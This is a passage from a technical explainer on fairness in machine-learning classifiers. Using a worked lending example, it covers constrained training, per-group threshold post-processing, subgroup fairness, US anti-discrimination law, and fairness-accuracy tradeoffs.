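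−ln[ (Σ pq)² / (Σ p² × Σ q²) ]

For the lender this is 0.54, and it would be zero only if both groups had the same share at every score. On four tabular datasets and one image dataset, the penalty narrowed gaps in selection rates and true positive rates while keeping accuracy competitive. The balance between accuracy and fairness also depended less on the training settings than with earlier penalties.

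*OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to gradient-boosted trees, a leading type of model for tables such as credit records. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The penalty is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which pairs people of equal rank in the two groups and averages the squared differences between their scores. The lender's groups differ by 0.3 across 60% of the ranks, so the penalty is 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.054.

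Each person's score affects the penalty at a rate of:

(2 / size of their group) × (their score − the score at their rank in the other group)

A group 2 applicant with a score of 0.5 has the same rank within their group as group 1 applicants with 0.8, so the penalty pushes that applicant's score up. It pushes the scores of group 1's middle applicants down towards 0.2. New trees can make these changes only where the features distinguish the groups. Feldman and colleagues' feature repair moves the same people in the same directions, but before training.

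Shilova and colleagues report that their method traded off accuracy and fairness better than the alternatives they tested, including with more than two groups. They contrast it with FairGBM, a 2022 boosting method that sets limits on group error rates but trains on smooth substitutes for those rates.

A distance between the two groups' score distributions is still only a proxy for the difference in their acceptance rates, unless the distance is zero. If everyone in group 1 scored 0.61 and everyone in group 2 scored 0.59, the squared distance would be only 0.0004, but a lender using a threshold of 0.6 would accept all of group 1 and none of group 2.

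### Turning the constraint into prices

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids stand-ins by using a randomised classifier, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each decision. Its error rate and selection rates are averages of the individual classifiers' rates, weighted by the probability of picking each one. These averages change smoothly as the probabilities change, even though each classifier's own decisions still change in jumps.

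The method, called exponentiated gradient, is a game between a learner, which trains classifiers, and an auditor, which sets prices:

1. Write the criterion as linear inequalities. For demographic parity, each group a has two: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1) ≤ ε, and the same with the left side reversed. The number ε is the tolerance.
2. Give each inequality k a price λ_k of zero or more, with the total capped at B. Let v_k be the value of its left side. The learner tries to minimize, and the auditor to maximize, the Lagrangian: error + Σ λ_k(v_k − ε).
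3. The learner trains the best single classifier at the current prices.
4. The auditor adds η(v_k − ε) to a running total θ_k for each inequality, where η is the step size. The new price is λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)), so repeated violations quickly become expensive.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither the average classifier nor the average prices could be improved by more than a chosen amount ν. The final classifier picks one of the rounds at random and uses that round's classifier.

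Step 3 needs no special fairness software, because the prices only change how much each training record counts. Suppose both kinds of error cost 1, and the current prices amount to a charge of 0.3 for each acceptance in group 1 and a credit of 0.3 for each in group 2. The learner's costs are then:

| | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Correct decision | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
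| Group 1, would repay | 0.3 | 1 | accept | 0.7 |
| Group 1, would default | 1.3 | 0 | refuse | 1.3 |
| Group 2, would repay | −0.3 | 1 | accept | 1.3 |
| Group 2, would default | 0.7 | 0 | refuse | 0.7 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any program that accepts weighted records can do this training. In the lending example, a penalty of 0.18 gives the same weights as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, up to a constant factor. Reweighing fixes the penalty from the base rates before training, while exponentiated gradient keeps adjusting it in response to the classifier's decisions. If the penalty rose above 1, some correct decisions would flip, as they do in relabelling.

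The same method works for equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity, but not for predictive parity or calibration. The last two concern the people whom the classifier selects or gives a certain score. That set changes with the classifier, so the constraints are not linear.

### The price in the lending example

The lender cares about profit, so the price can be in the same units. With a price of 0.3 per loan, charged in group 1 and credited in group 2, the expected values of a loan are:

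| Score | Profit without the price | Group 1, with the price | Group 2, with the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.30 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The lender now does best with the equal-rate solution from earlier, accepting group 1 applicants who score 0.8 and group 2 applicants who score 0.5 or 0.8. Any price from 0.25 to 0.5 makes this solution optimal. Below 0.25, the lender still loses money on group 2 applicants who score 0.5, so its decisions don't change. Above 0.5, the lender would refuse everyone in group 1.

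The price can also be used to prove that no other solution with equal rates is more profitable. When the rates are equal, the groups get the same number of loans, so the charges and credits cancel and the price doesn't change the total profit. The solution above has the highest profit of all possible decisions when the price is included, so it also has the highest real profit among those with equal rates. That profit is 275, compared with 350 under a single threshold.

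A loan at score s earns 2.5s − 1.5, so the price moves the lender's threshold to 0.6 + 0.4 × price in group 1 and 0.6 − 0.4 × price in group 2. At a price of 0.3, the thresholds are 0.72 and 0.48. Constraining training therefore has the same effect here as setting a separate threshold for each group. If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further, because the charges and credits must balance when weighted by group size. For example, if group 1 were nine times as large as group 2, a charge of 0.03 in group 1 would go with a credit of 0.27 in group 2.

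The randomisation matters when the lender allows some gap between the selection rates, say 10 percentage points. At a penalty of exactly 0.25, accepting group 2's middle applicants and refusing them are equally good. Accepting them at random with probability 2/3 gives group 2 a selection rate of 40% and the lender a profit of 300. Two applicants with identical records may then get different decisions.

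All this assumes that the model takes group membership as an input. If its only input is the score, the charges and credits partly cancel within each score. At a score of 0.8, there are 300 more applicants from group 1 than from group 2, and the 700 loans together earn 350. The lender makes these loans until the price reaches 350/300, or about 1.17, and then stops lending altogether.

Exponentiated gradient produces a classifier that doesn't need a person's group as an input, which Agarwal and colleagues count as an advantage of their method. But in their tests they gave every method the protected attribute, both in training and afterwards, so the results don't show how well exponentiated gradient works without it.

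### What the guarantee requires

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final classifier's error exceeds that of the best randomised classifier satisfying the constraints by at most 2ν, plus a sampling error. The final classifier may exceed each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus another sampling error. This second sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the group concerned, so halving it takes four times as many records. The gap for a small group can therefore be large on new data even if the classifier meets the limit in the training data.

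The proof assumes that the learner finds the best weighted classifier in every round, an assumption that Diana and colleagues also need for minimax training. It also compares the result only with mixtures of the chosen kind of model, so if the lender restricts itself to simple models, complex ones may offer a better solution.

Training for demographic parity across K groups takes at most 16B² × ln(2K + 1) / ν² rounds. With two groups, B = 20 and ν = 0.01, the maximum is about 100 million rounds. This guarantees that each group's selection rate exceeds its limit by no more than about 5 percentage points, before sampling error. The formula shows that the method converges, but the maximum is too high to predict how long training takes.

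To avoid a randomized classifier, one can train a classifier at each of a range of fixed weights on the fairness constraints and keep the best one. Demographic parity with two groups requires varying only one weight. With four groups, there are three weights for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many to search.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tested its method on census incomes, the COMPAS data, law students' bar exam results and Dutch census records. The method generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting thresholds. Reweighing often left large gaps between groups, and adjusting thresholds removed them but sometimes caused more errors. Most methods narrowed the gaps without much loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data.

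### Several classes and several criteria

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A lender might offer a loan at a low rate, at a high rate, or not at all. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extend the method to such cases in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach*. Their version of demographic parity requires each result to be equally common across groups, so nobody has to decide which results count as favourable. Their equalized odds criterion requires the same among people with the same true outcome. The learner gives each person a weight for every possible result and trains towards the one with the highest weight.

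They tested the method on seven multiclass datasets and three binary ones, and compared it with six other approaches. It improved fairness by up to 92%, though typical gains were smaller, and they report that it did not compromise the quality of predictions.

Their method can also enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. When base rates differ, McNamara's identity implies that no classifier for a yes-or-no outcome can satisfy both exactly and still do better than chance, so combining them is useful only if the user allows some violation of at least one.

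### Fairness for overlapping subgroups

A classifier can satisfy a criterion for race and for sex separately and still fail for the combination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. The classifier selects only black men and white women:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | All |
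|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can select both races at the same rate, and both sexes at the same rate, while selecting no black women. If the outcome is unrelated to race and sex, this classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for race alone and for sex alone.

The obvious remedy is to add a constraint for each combination, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations. Nor can a developer demand fairness for every conceivable set of people, because the people whom a classifier gets wrong are themselves a set. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define. For selection rates, they require every such subgroup g to satisfy:

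share of the population in g × |selection rate of g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

For black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For false positive rates, the first factor is the share of the population that is in g and lacks the outcome. Weighting by size avoids judging a classifier on very few people, but it gives small subgroups little protection. If a classifier selects half of the population but no one from a subgroup that makes up 1% of it, the left side is only 0.005.

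Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is essentially as hard as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. A rule that predicts those decisions well identifies a subgroup that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can always find such a rule, but ordinary learning software often does.

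Their training method is again a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and penalizes the learner for that one, instead of keeping a penalty for every subgroup. They prove that one version finds a nearly optimal solution in a reasonable number of steps if both players can solve their learning problems. Their experiment used a simpler, faster version, which is guaranteed to converge only in the long run.

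The experiment used records of 1,994 American communities. The classifier predicted which were among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the constraint limited differences in false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. With γ at 0.025, which would allow a 10-point gap for a subgroup of low-crime communities making up a quarter of the data, the error rate was about 12%. When the auditor could find no unfairness, the error rate was about 21%. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong 30% of the time, so full subgroup fairness halved the classifier's advantage over that simple rule. These rates come from the training data, and a better auditor might have found more violations.

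In later tests, Kearns and colleagues found that the problem is common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with reweighing or adversarial debiasing, or adjusted after training, often satisfied a criterion for each attribute separately but violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

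## Adjusting thresholds after training

In the lending example, constrained training had the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. A lender can also choose those thresholds directly, without changing the trained model. The standard method, by Hardt and colleagues, requires only a count of how many people at each score in each group have the outcome.

### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

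Suppose first that the lender has bought only decisions, not scores. For each group it can choose two probabilities. It approves people the classifier accepted with probability p₁, and people the classifier refused with probability p₀. The group's new rates are:

- new TPR = TPR × p₁ + (1 − TPR) × p₀
- new FPR = FPR × p₁ + (1 − FPR) × p₀

If each probability is 0 or 1, we approve nobody, approve everybody, follow the classifier or do the opposite. Plotted as (FPR, TPR), these four rules are the corners of a quadrilateral, and other probabilities give every point inside it. In group 1 the corners are (0%, 0%), (100%, 100%), (24.4%, 67.8%) and (75.6%, 32.2%). In group 2 the first two are the same, and the last two are (6.8%, 39.0%) and (93.2%, 61.0%).

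Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both quadrilaterals. The expected loss and the two equalities are linear in the four probabilities, so finding the shared point with the lowest expected loss is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

For our lender, the best shared point is an FPR of 16.3% and a TPR of 45.2%. To reach it, the lender approves a random two thirds of the people the classifier accepted in group 1. In group 2, it approves everyone the classifier accepted and a random 10% of the 800 people the classifier refused. Most of those 800 have a score of 0.2, but the lender can't see that. Its profit falls from 350 to 208.

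The program can have several optimal solutions. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes a case where half of all people have the outcome and both types of error count equally. Raising all four probabilities by the same amount then leaves the number of errors unchanged, as long as none exceeds 1. The software may therefore determine whether more or fewer people are approved.

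### Starting from scores

Scores let the lender choose which applicants' decisions to change. Each threshold gives one point on a group's ROC curve, and choosing randomly between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their two points. The lender can therefore reach every point between the diagonal, where decisions are random, and the curve, after replacing any inward dips in the curve with straight lines.

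Equalized odds requires a pair of true and false positive rates that every group can achieve. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate available to all groups is the one on the lowest ROC curve, which belongs to the group that the score predicts worst at that rate.

Equalized odds usually requires some random decisions. With a fixed threshold for each group, the groups can have the same true and false positive rates only where their ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody. If one group's curve is higher, the lender has to move that group to a point below its curve, which no single threshold can do. Hardt and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The lender refuses everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the upper one, and decides by a weighted coin toss in between.

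Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. If scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group can achieve any true positive rate without a lottery. Our lender has only three scores, so it needs a lottery to accept only some of the applicants in a group who share a score.

### The lender's best solutions

The lender can find the best solution under equal opportunity by calculating the effect of raising the shared TPR one percentage point at a time. Between 39.0% and 67.8%, each point earns 3.69 in group 1, where the lender is still accepting people who score 0.8, and loses 2.05 in group 2, where it has moved on to people who score 0.5. Above 67.8%, each point loses money in both groups. The lender therefore stops at 67.8%, which leaves decisions in group 1 unchanged and funds 78.6% of group 2's middle applicants.

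The population has 1,000 people who would repay and 1,000 who would default, so each point of TPR earns the lender 10 and each point of FPR costs 15. Under equalized odds, the lender does best where the two groups' curves cross, at an FPR of 21.8%. Below that rate, group 1's curve is lower, and an extra point of FPR brings 2.78 points of TPR, which earn 27.8. Above it, group 2's curve is lower, and an extra point of FPR brings only 1.44 points of TPR, which earn 14.4, less than the 15 lost.

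At that point it funds 59.2% of group 2's middle applicants and only 89.5% of group 1's top applicants.

| | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, group 1 | 500 | 500 | 448 | 500 |
| Loans, group 2 | 200 | 436 | 378 | 500 |
| TPR, group 1 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 60.7% | 67.8% |
| TPR, group 2 | 39.0% | 67.8% | 60.7% | 75.6% |
| FPR, group 1 | 24.4% | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.4% |
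| FPR, group 2 | 6.8% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| PPV, group 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| PPV, group 2 | 80.0% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 62.0% |
| Profit | 350 | 291 | 279 | 275 |

Under equalized odds, the lender refuses about 52 people in group 1 who score 0.8, 42 of whom would have repaid. Compared with equal opportunity, equalized odds gives people who would repay a lower chance of a loan in both groups, and it earns the lender less. But it also leads to about 29 fewer defaults in group 2 and 10 fewer in group 1. Someone would prefer it here only if they cared about reducing those defaults or valued equal false positive rates for their own sake.

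Meeting equalized odds costs the lender 71 in profit when the adjustment uses scores, compared with 142 when it uses only decisions, because the lender then has to choose its extra borrowers without knowing their scores.

### Why the score and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is Bayes-optimal given the features and the group, the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds or equal opportunity can be derived from the score and the group alone. A lender with such a score could therefore do no better by building a fair classifier from all the applicants' features. The same holds for any criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and decisions.

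The proof starts from any fair classifier and builds a new rule that uses only the score and the group. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same score and group and gives the applicant the decision that the original classifier would give that person. Everyone with the same score and group has the same chance of repaying, so other features carry no further information about repayment. The new rule therefore has the same selection rates, error rates and expected cost as the original classifier, which gained nothing by using other features.

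*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates the result that the best rule under demographic parity or equal opportunity sets a threshold for each group. The thresholds can again be read as the effect of a credit or charge on loans, which under equal opportunity applies only to loans that are repaid, rather than to every loan as under demographic parity. A credit of 0.5 for each repaid loan in group 2 makes a loan at a score of 0.5 break even, so the threshold for that group is 0.5. The matching charge in group 1 is only 0.35 for each repaid loan, because that group has more people who would repay, and it gives a threshold of about 0.70.

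Hardt and colleagues also bound the extra expected loss when the score is not exactly Bayes-optimal. The bound depends on d, the largest difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people above the threshold under the real score and the share under the ideal score. If the loss per decision is at most 1, the derived classifier's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most 2√2 × d. When d is 5 percentage points, the bound is a loose 0.14.

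### When the model throws away what fairness needs

The result applies to scores that retain all relevant information. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which ordinary training discards exactly the information a fair classifier would use.

In their example, the group A, a single feature X and the outcome Y are each 0 or 1, and half of all people have Y = 1. A matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε. If ε = 5%, A matches Y 95% of the time and X matches it 90% of the time. When A and X disagree, A is more likely to match Y, so the most accurate classifier predicts Y = A.

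That classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing uses only the classifier's decisions and group membership, which here carry the same information. It can therefore equalize the error rates only by accepting both groups at the same rate, which makes it wrong half the time. Predicting Y = X would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10%.

The lender could have avoided this failure by training the model to estimate probabilities instead of making decisions. The ideal score is 0.99 or 0.68 in the group with A = 1, depending on X, and 0.32 or 0.01 in the other group, so a threshold between the two values in each group recovers X exactly.

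Woodworth and colleagues' other example shows that training the model to estimate probabilities doesn't always solve the problem. Here the model has to be simple, for instance a linear model that can use only one feature. The trained model uses A and ignores X, so post-processing again produces a constant. The average squared error is 0.25, while a fair model of the same kind could achieve 0.09. They conclude that fairness sometimes has to be imposed during training, and propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then using the other half to adjust the outputs.

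The examples are extreme because group membership is the best predictor in both. They still show the risk, which is greatest when a developer keeps only the model's decisions or heavily restricts the model.

### Estimating thresholds from data

A lender also has to estimate the rates it wants to equalize. Exact equality in a sample is often impossible. If a sample has two people who would repay in one group and three in the other, the first group's TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The two rates are equal only when the classifier accepts all five people or none of them.

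Even checking a classifier takes a lot of data. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for how many records are enough to distinguish a classifier with equal rates from one with a gap of at least α. For the lender's population, it gives about 50,000 records for a gap of 10 points and 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, so fewer would probably be enough, but the lender would need far more if one group made up 2% of applicants.

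Software packages now fit such thresholds automatically. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one widely used tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice and education. The tool reduced disparity for 9 of the 14 models whose original gap in selection rates was above 20 percentage points. It also did so for the other five once Narla either ignored very small groups or fitted the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. When the original gap was below 5 points, the tool increased disparity for 3 of 4 models. Models tend to perform better on their training data than on new data, so thresholds fitted to the training data can be wrong for new applicants.

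Narla also found that identical runs gave different results because the tool's lottery drew new random numbers each time, until Narla set a fixed random seed. A lender that uses the tool without a fixed seed might approve an application one day and refuse the same application the next.

### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to the 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid a serious default. Such a lender loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much on a borrower who defaults as it gains on one who doesn't. They compared the profit under each rule with the profit from setting the most profitable threshold for each race.

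| Share of maximum profit | Credit scores | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 99.3% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 83.1% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 78.6% |

Using one threshold for everyone earned slightly less than the maximum profit because people of different races with the same score defaulted at somewhat different rates. Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were more accurate for white people than for the other groups, and the lender could no longer profit from that extra accuracy. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would not default. Under demographic parity, black people who would not default qualified more easily than others who would not default, whereas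 with one threshold they qualified less easily.

The rules rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ, so the study does not establish a general loss for each criterion. Its percentages are also not estimates of what real lenders would lose, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, whereas the chance of default on a particular new loan at the break-even score was about 2%. They chose the broader outcome because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

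### Changing only the uncertain cases

Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed in 2012, changes decisions only near the threshold. The user chooses a distance θ. The method then accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group whose score is within θ of the threshold and refuses everyone from the other group in the same range. *fairmodels* (2021), a paper on fairness software, gives an example with a threshold of 0.6 and a θ of 0.1, so the affected scores run from 0.5 to 0.7. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), other software searches for the θ that best meets a chosen criterion.

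This amounts to setting two thresholds, 0.6 + θ for one group and 0.6 − θ for the other. With θ at 0.15, our lender would accept all of group 2's middle applicants and change nothing in group 1. This is the most profitable way to satisfy demographic parity. With θ at 0.25, the lender would refuse everybody in group 1. Moving both thresholds by the same distance is the best way to equalize selection rates only when the groups are equally large. Otherwise, reject-option classification loses more accuracy than necessary.

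*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, suggests that the method fits well with treating similar people alike because it adjusts individual cases. Whether it does depends on the rule used near the threshold. In its basic form, the method gives opposite decisions to two people who both score 0.6 if they belong to different groups.

In tests on private synthetic data, *Where to Intervene?* found that adjusting outputs reduced the gaps between groups more than changing the data or the training did. Reject-option classification did so most consistently. The method of Pleiss and colleagues, which keeps scores calibrated, was the least predictable.

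### Thresholds for predictive parity

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single threshold on calibrated scores is sure to achieve predictive parity (equal PPVs) only if everyone it selects has the highest score. Our lender meets this condition at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.4 its PPVs differ, and to equalize them it could accept only 120 of group 2's 300 middle applicants. This would hold the group with fewer loans to a higher standard, which Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, expect to be common in practice.

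They also derived the most profitable rule in general. Once the lender has fixed the PPV that both groups must have, every loan earns the same amount on average. If that amount is positive, the lender wants as many loans as possible. How it gets them depends on the group's base rate:

- If the required PPV is above the group's base rate, the lender accepts everyone above a threshold, as usual.
- If it is below the base rate, the lender accepts everyone below a threshold and refuses the best applicants.

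Suppose loans were still profitable at a PPV of 50%, and the lender had to match that figure in group 1, where 59% would repay. Accepting everyone would make the PPV too high, so to lend to as many people as possible at exactly 50%, the lender would accept all 500 people who score 0.2 or 0.5 but only 200 of the 500 who score 0.8. It would reject 300 of the applicants most likely to repay.

Under predictive parity, the best policy overall can be to refuse the most reliable people in one group. In one of Baumann and colleagues' invented populations, the group with the higher base rate is only a tenth the size of the other. Changing decisions in the large group is expensive, so the lender sets the shared PPV to suit that group and meets it in the small group by refusing the most reliable people there. A regulator that required predictive parity would need a further rule to prevent this.

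Canetti and colleagues show how to avoid part of the conflict between criteria by leaving some cases undecided. Our lender could set aside 300 people in group 1 who score 0.8 and 300 in group 2 who score 0.2. The remaining 700 in each group would have the same distribution of scores, so any single threshold would give the two groups equal selection rates, error rates and PPVs. But somebody still has to decide the other 600 cases, and the theorems apply to the whole process.

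### When the lender does not know the group

All these rules require the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision. If the group is unknown, the lender can estimate it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) uses a threshold that varies with the applicant's likely group membership, estimated from their features. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) describes the best classifiers both when the group is available and when it isn't.

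The most general version comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, who also allow more than two possible decisions. For demographic parity between two equally large groups, their rule values a loan to our applicants at:

2.5s − 1.5 + price × [P(group 2 | x) − P(group 1 | x)]

When the features x determine the group, the bracket is 1 or −1 and the rule is the same as before. When x gives only partial information about the group, the credit is smaller. A middle applicant who is 90% likely to be in group 2 gets 0.8 times the full credit, which is the amount given when x shows for certain that the applicant is in group 2. An applicant from group 1 with the same features gets the same credit.

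If the score is the only feature, the rule gives credit to the wrong people. Half of the people who score 0.5 are in group 2, so they never get credit. It goes instead to people who score 0.2, most of whom are in group 2 and most of whom would default.

In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) propose a simpler method for models that take the group as an input. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each group, and averages the two scores. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the method reduced the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original model's.

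Averaging removes only the model's direct use of the group, so it guarantees demographic parity only if the other features are unrelated to the group, which is rarely true. Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining violation of equalized odds is at most half of the average difference between the two runs, but our lender is a counterexample. Its score does not use the group, so the two runs are identical and the bound is zero, yet among people who would repay, the average score is 13.9 points higher in group 1.

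### Whether the decision may depend on the group

With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. In American law this is disparate treatment, which is generally illegal in hiring and lending, and a good motive does not normally excuse it.

Section 703(l) of Title VII also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, added this ban. It ended race-norming, the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of reporting aptitude test results as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. Read literally, the ban rules out separate thresholds and reject-option classification for such tests, as well as Feldman and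 colleagues' feature repair, which replaces a score with one based on rank within the group.

The ban covers hiring and promotion, but not lending, university admission or criminal justice. The statute does not define "employment-related test", so it is less clear whether it covers a model that ranks people based on their résumés. An employer that set separate thresholds for such a model would still be subject to the general prohibition on disparate treatment.

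The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes, though it has no clause about test scores. Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so many lenders also lack the data they would need to set thresholds by group. Public bodies must comply with the Constitution, and courts applying it are stricter about classifying people by race than by sex. The federal retreat from disparate impact doesn't change any of these limits.

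Developers have more freedom before a model makes decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because too few black and Hispanic firefighters had passed. But it allowed employers designing a test to consider how to make it fair to all groups. Many researchers therefore use the protected attribute in training and withhold it from the finished model.

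*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines models that are trained to reduce disparities between groups but don't take group membership as an input when making predictions. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model reconstructs it and in effect applies separate thresholds. If they reveal it partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whichever group they belong to.

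They illustrated this with invented hiring records in which past decisions depended only on experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. A classifier trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint nearly equalized men's and women's hiring rates, but by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and helped some long-haired men with much less experience.

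Lipton and colleagues also found the effect in real applications to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate bias. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The constraint changed 43 acceptances to rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose records resembled men's.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any pair of selection rates, a group-blind model cannot be more accurate than separate thresholds. In census data on income, the constrained model selected women at 29% of the rate for men, and separate thresholds raised this to 53% with the same accuracy. They compared only one constrained method, and a better one might have come closer to the results of separate thresholds, but the proof applies to all such methods. Like Hardt and colleagues' result, the proof assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities.

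Supporters of separate thresholds see other advantages in them. Within each group, the people most likely to have the outcome are selected first. A lender can make sure that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a loan. Policymakers can also see and debate the two thresholds, whereas the settings of a training constraint are much harder to interpret.

Separate thresholds remain unacceptable to someone who thinks people with equal risks should be treated equally. Under equal opportunity, an applicant with a score of 0.5 has no chance of a loan in group 1 and a 78.6% chance in group 2. But anyone who objects to this should also object to a group-blind model that produces similar rates by using hair length. A law that forbids separate thresholds and permits such a model protects the appearance of equal treatment more than equal treatment itself.

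Under such a law, our lender, whose score contains no proxies, could give group 2's middle applicants the same 78.6% chance of a loan only by giving group 1's middle applicants that chance too. Its profit would fall to 232 instead of 291. Another 236 people in group 1 would get loans, half of them would default, and the gap in true positive rates would still be 20 percentage points.

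## What equality costs and how the methods compare

Every criterion so far has cost the lender some profit. The remaining questions are whether equality must reduce accuracy, which method loses the least, and who bears the loss. They need separate answers because the method that loses the least can still put the whole loss on one group.

### The least that equal selection can cost

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit on accuracy that applies to every method of achieving demographic parity. If a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, then:

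error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ gap in base rates

A classifier that made no mistakes would select each group at its base rate, and each mistake changes the number selected by one. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. If two groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. In the lending example that gap is 0.18, so at least one group must have an error rate of 0.09 or more. If the lender allowed selection rates to differ by 0.10, the minimum sum of the two error rates would fall to 0.08.

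The lender's error rate is already 29% in each group, so the limit does not bind. In fact, demographic parity costs this lender no accuracy at all:

| | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 71.0% | 350 |
| Equal opportunity | 71.0% | 291 |
| Equalized odds | 69.4% | 279 |
| Demographic parity | 71.0% | 275 |

Lending to group 2's middle applicants leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, because half of them would repay. It still costs money, because the lender loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. A criterion that reduces accuracy only slightly can therefore still be expensive for a business whose errors have unequal costs.

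The limit matters more as predictions improve, since better data can remove other errors but not these. Equal opportunity and equalized odds have no such limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies both.

Zhao and Gordon's limit also applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, regardless of group size. If group 2 made up 2% of applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could equalize selection rates by accepting defaulters equal to 18% of that group. Its overall accuracy would be 99.6%, and every mistake would be in group 2.

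### When capacity is scarce

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by enforcing equal opportunity in four problems where an organisation could help only a fixed number of cases. They worked on three of the problems with the governments concerned and built the fourth from public data.

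| Problem | Cases selected | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to prevent jail bookings, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | 12% | race |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | 500 | 43% | neighbourhood income |
| Support for students likely to drop out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | over-age for their grade or not |
| Help for school projects likely to miss their funding goal, DonorsChoose | 1,000 | 24% | school poverty |

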